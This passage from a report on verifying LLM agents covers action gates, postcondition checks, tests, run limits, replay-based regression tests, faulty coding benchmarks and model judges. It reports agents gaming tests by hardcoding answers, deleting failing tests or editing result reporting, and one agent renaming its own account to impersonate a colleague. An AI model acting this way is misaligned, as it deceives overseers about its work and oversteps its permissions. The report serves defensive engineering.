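| Apply the baggage allowance correctly | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Respect basic-economy restrictions | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

*ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a deterministic check can still be wrong, and recommends testing coded rules like any other program. The baggage gate was wrong 95% of the time, and it would have been wrong about the same calls on every run. The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate.

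The gain also has limits. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's rules and tested them on the same tasks. Each rejection also came with a reason, which may have helped the agent as much as the block did. In the retail tasks, where the tools already enforce their own rules, the gates brought no gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success on the airline tasks rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but each task was run only five times and the result was not replicated.

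A gate can also leave the agent stuck. On one airline task, GPT-4o mini kept running into the same rejection and failed all five times. In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a language model checked each action of two small open models. After a rejection, the agents completed the task in at most 21% of cases, and almost never in the harder retail tasks. Runs used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, partly because of an added planning stage.

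*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) also used a language model as the gate, on the same airline domain and on retail tasks, and found no significant drop in forbidden changes. The model read only a shortened record of the conversation, with each message cut to 800 characters. In one run it rejected a legitimate change to an order five times because the text showing that the order was still pending was at character 950. The comparison with Reddy and colleagues therefore doesn't prove that code makes better gates than models, but a gate that queries the database directly avoids this fault.

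Code can also base checks on a conversation, if it uses only the reliable parts. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into gates that accept facts from tool results and the user's messages, but never from the model's own claims.

Checks on single calls can't enforce rules about order, such as "run the tests before each commit", unless the harness keeps a record of what has already happened. They can also miss indirect actions, such as when an agent barred from calling the delete command writes a script that deletes the files and runs it. *ActPlane* (2026) addresses both problems by enforcing rules in the operating system, where it can track what a script does and record earlier events in the session.

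A postcondition check reads the state again after the action, so it can catch a booking that the agent reports as complete but that never reached the database. Im's version compares only whether a task called for a change with whether one occurred. In 120 conversations labeled by two people, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but only 24 of the 53 wrong decisions about changes overall. Most of the errors it missed were changes that the task called for but that the agent made with the wrong content or at the wrong time. A postcondition check also runs too late to stop an email from being sent.

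### Builds, type checks and tests

Code can check more aspects of software than of most other work. A build fails if a file is missing or the syntax is wrong. A type checker detects, without running the program, when a function receives text where it needs a number. Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A harness can require all of these checks to pass before it accepts a change, but the program can still fail on an input that no test covers.

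The same idea works for spreadsheets. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) describes a business agent whose server recalculates every formula after an edit and reads the values back through a separate program. A small model then compares the values with the task. Over 400 tasks, this raised the score from 89.75% to 91.25%. The check raised no false alarms, but it found only 8 of 40 faulty results, and the agent repaired 6 of those. The study evaluates a product that Dastidar's company sells.

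### Limits on repetition, time and cost

The last group of checks applies to the run as a whole. The harness tracks repeated calls, steps, time and spending, and stops the agent when any of these reaches its limit. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) warns that repeated small failures can use up a run's budget or corrupt its intermediate state before the agent detects the problem.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A limit of ten turns without any change in the environment would have ended the run much sooner, but it would not have restored the account name.

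Counting identical calls won't catch an agent that rewords its search each time, and a strict time limit can stop a run that only needed another hour. The developer also has to decide what happens at the limit. Sah and colleagues let the agent revise a rejected action up to three times per turn, then accepted its last proposal even if it broke a rule. This kept the experiment's runs going, but in ordinary use it would only delay a prohibited action. Im's strictest setting instead ended the conversation and handed it to a person.

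### The value of a check and a retry

If every step of a run has to succeed, and each does so with probability 0.99 independently of the others, the chance that all 100 steps succeed is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

It falls below one half at step 69. Now suppose that a check catches 90% of the errors and the agent may retry once, again with a 99% chance of success. The success rate per step becomes

0.99 + 0.01 × 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.9989,

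and 0.9989¹⁰⁰ is about 0.90. Of the runs that still fail, more than nine in ten do so because of an error that the check missed, so nobody gets a warning.

Dastidar gives a more general formula, which includes the harm a check can do:

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

Here p is the success rate of a step without the check, c is the share of errors that the check catches, and r is the share of caught errors that the agent repairs. f is the share of correct steps that the check wrongly flags, and b is the share of those that the agent breaks by "correcting" them. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

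| Assumptions | All 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| No check | 37% |
| Catches 90% of errors, 99% of retries succeed | 90% |
| The same, but only half of the retries succeed | 58% |
| The same as the second row, but the agent also breaks 0.5% of correct steps | 55% |
| Catches 20% of errors, 75% of repairs succeed | 43% |

The last row uses the rates from the spreadsheet test, which apply to whole tasks and so only roughly indicate what such a check would do at each step. With the figures in the second row, the check stops being worthwhile if it leads the agent to break more than about 0.9% of its correct steps.

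The weakest assumption is that errors are independent. An agent that has misunderstood the task will probably make the same mistake when it retries, and an early error can affect everything after it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independent errors as a useful baseline that experiments haven't confirmed, and suggests that long runs tend either to go well or to go completely wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) attributes failures in long runs to a single early mistake that the agent rarely catches or reverses, rather than to more frequent errors. The 37% could also be too pessimistic, since an agent can recover from some mistakes without any check.

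But agents often fail to use the evidence they have. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. (The sample has no successful runs, so it doesn't show how often agents notice such evidence and recover.)

The calculation also assumes that the agent can undo a failed step. Restoring the agent's own state to the point just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. Retrying after a wrong payment adds a second payment, so the check has to happen before the agent sends the money.

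### Regression tests from recorded runs

Before releasing a new version of an agent, developers also need regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Running the whole agent again is expensive and gives varying results, so a test can instead play back the tool responses from a recorded run. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving a new model the recorded responses and comparing its conclusions with the old model's, without touching any live system.

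Replaying recorded tool responses works only while the new agent makes the same calls as the old one. Suppose the old agent searched the mailbox and then opened two emails. If the new agent looks up the sender's address first, the recording has no response for that lookup. If it edits a file that the old agent left alone, any later recorded response that includes the file will show it without the edit. The new agent's path may be just as good, but replay can't establish that.

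A sample test in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) passes only if the agent calls the same tools in the same order as an approved run. Such a test will often fail on harmless differences, because runs can diverge within their first few dozen tokens even at temperature 0. It makes sense when the sequence of calls is a requirement, for instance when the agent must check a customer's identity before changing an order. Otherwise it's better to test the final state in a copy of the environment that can respond to any call.

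*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) replays part of a run and executes the rest with new code. In one example, a user wants to trade about $1,000 worth of stock, but the tool reads the amount as a number of shares and sells 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The test replays the model's recorded call and runs the repaired tool, which should now refuse the trade. If the test also replayed the tool's response, it would show the bad sale whatever the new code did.

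To see what such tests catch, Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools in six examples like this one. Partial replays detected 51 of the changes, and full replays detected none. No test based on these recordings could have detected 110 of the others, because each recording covers only one input. The examples were short and used simulated models, so they show that the method works in principle but not how well it works on a long run. Their program stops with an error if the new code makes more or fewer recorded calls than before, and the developer then has to make a new recording.

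### When a repeatable test is wrong

A test can give the same wrong verdict every time. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited tasks (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark).

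In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One task's tests required a function named get_annotation, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work beyond what was described. For example, one task described a single repair to a mathematics library, but its tests covered three.

A model can pass such tests if it has already seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled from the software's release notes a parameter that the task didn't mention.

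OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, counted 200 broken tasks, and software engineers counted 249. Some tests accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review, so such faults seem easy to overlook.

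Many of the experiments in earlier sections used SWE-bench Verified. Its faulty tests probably distort the comparisons in those experiments less than the absolute scores, because the same tests applied to both sides of each comparison.

### Flaky tests and gamed tests

A flaky test passes on one run and fails on the next although the code hasn't changed. Common causes are dependence on the clock, the network, or the order in which tests run. Results can also differ between machines. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI uses only the 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure.

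If each of 1,000 tests fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, about 63% of complete runs will have at least one false failure (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). An agent may respond by trying to fix correct code. Rerunning until everything passes can hide real faults. If a fault makes a test fail only half the time, the test has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. It's safer to hold the clock, random seed and test order constant, and to leave out any tests that still give inconsistent results until someone has repaired them.

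An agent can also satisfy a test without doing the task. It might return the expected answers for the tested inputs, delete a failing test, or change the program that reports the results. The harness can prevent some of this by keeping the tests where the agent can't edit them and by checking that all of them ran. Hidden tests with different inputs catch answers written for the visible tests, but none of these measures helps if the tests check the wrong thing.

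### What code can't decide

Code can count the words in a report and check that every link works, but it can't judge whether the argument is convincing or whether an experiment was worth running. Even written rules can need interpretation. When Im and a colleague judged whether an agent had followed company policy, they agreed in only 74% of cases after meeting to align their criteria.

Model judges can help with such questions, but even a consistent one may be wrong. The small model that Im used repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, yet it passed 92.3% of the conversations that had failed according to the final state of the database. It let through all 11 forbidden changes. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, let through six. With the policy document in its prompt, it caught all 11, but it also marked as failures 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right.

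It seems to help if the judge is asked a narrow question and didn't do the work itself. When Dastidar had the same model edit and check the spreadsheets, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two, although this was a single run.

A judge will sometimes approve bad work or reject good work, so it should be able to send work back or refer it to a person, but not authorize irreversible actions. In the email case, a model could flag messages that look like spam, but the delete tool would still require the user's token.
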